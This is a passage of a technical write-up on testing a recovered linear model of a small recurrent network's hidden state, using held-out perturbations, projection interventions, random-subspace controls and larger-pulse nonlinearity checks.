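The outside perturbations should come from two separate groups. One contains perturbations that pulses through E can produce, which test the model directly, and the other contains the rest, which test whether E covered enough directions. In the four-unit toy network, a model built from a Hankel matrix of depth 2 predicts that the perturbation (1, 1, 0, -2) has no effect. The first two outputs stay the same, but later outputs change, by as much as 0.32 at seven steps after the perturbation. Pulses through E never reach unit 4, so this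 would be a gap in the experiment rather than an error in the algorithm.

A further intervention removes part of a perturbation after it has entered the network. The experimenter can replace the recorded change in the hidden state, δ, with P δ, where P = Φ Ψ^T is the projection from the earlier section. This should hardly change the later outputs, while replacing δ with δ - P δ should return them almost to the baseline. If both happen, the recovered variables carry nearly all of that perturbation's effect.

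Repeating the interventions in random subspaces of equal dimension provides a baseline for the results, but fully random directions are a weak control in a large network. The squared output change from a random perturbation of size 1 averages to the trace of the observability Gramian divided by n, the number of hidden units. For the three-unit network over two steps, this average is 1.02, compared with 3.007 for the most effective direction. If the same two observable directions were in a network with 4,096 hidden units, the average would be 0.0007, and almost any method that used the outputs would beat it.

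A stricter control draws the random subspaces from the span of the recorded hidden responses, so that they contain only directions that pulses excite. The leading principal components are another useful comparison. The probability that the recovered subspace does better than all of 999 random ones by chance is 1 in 1,000.

Finally, the experimenter repeats the held-out test with pulses two, four and eight times larger, and continues until the error passes a limit chosen in advance. For the one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(0.9 h(t)), the late responses fall about 10 percent below the linear prediction when the pulse size is a little under 0.3. Comparing this size with the hidden state's normal change from one step to the next would show whether the model covers the changes that occur in ordinary use.
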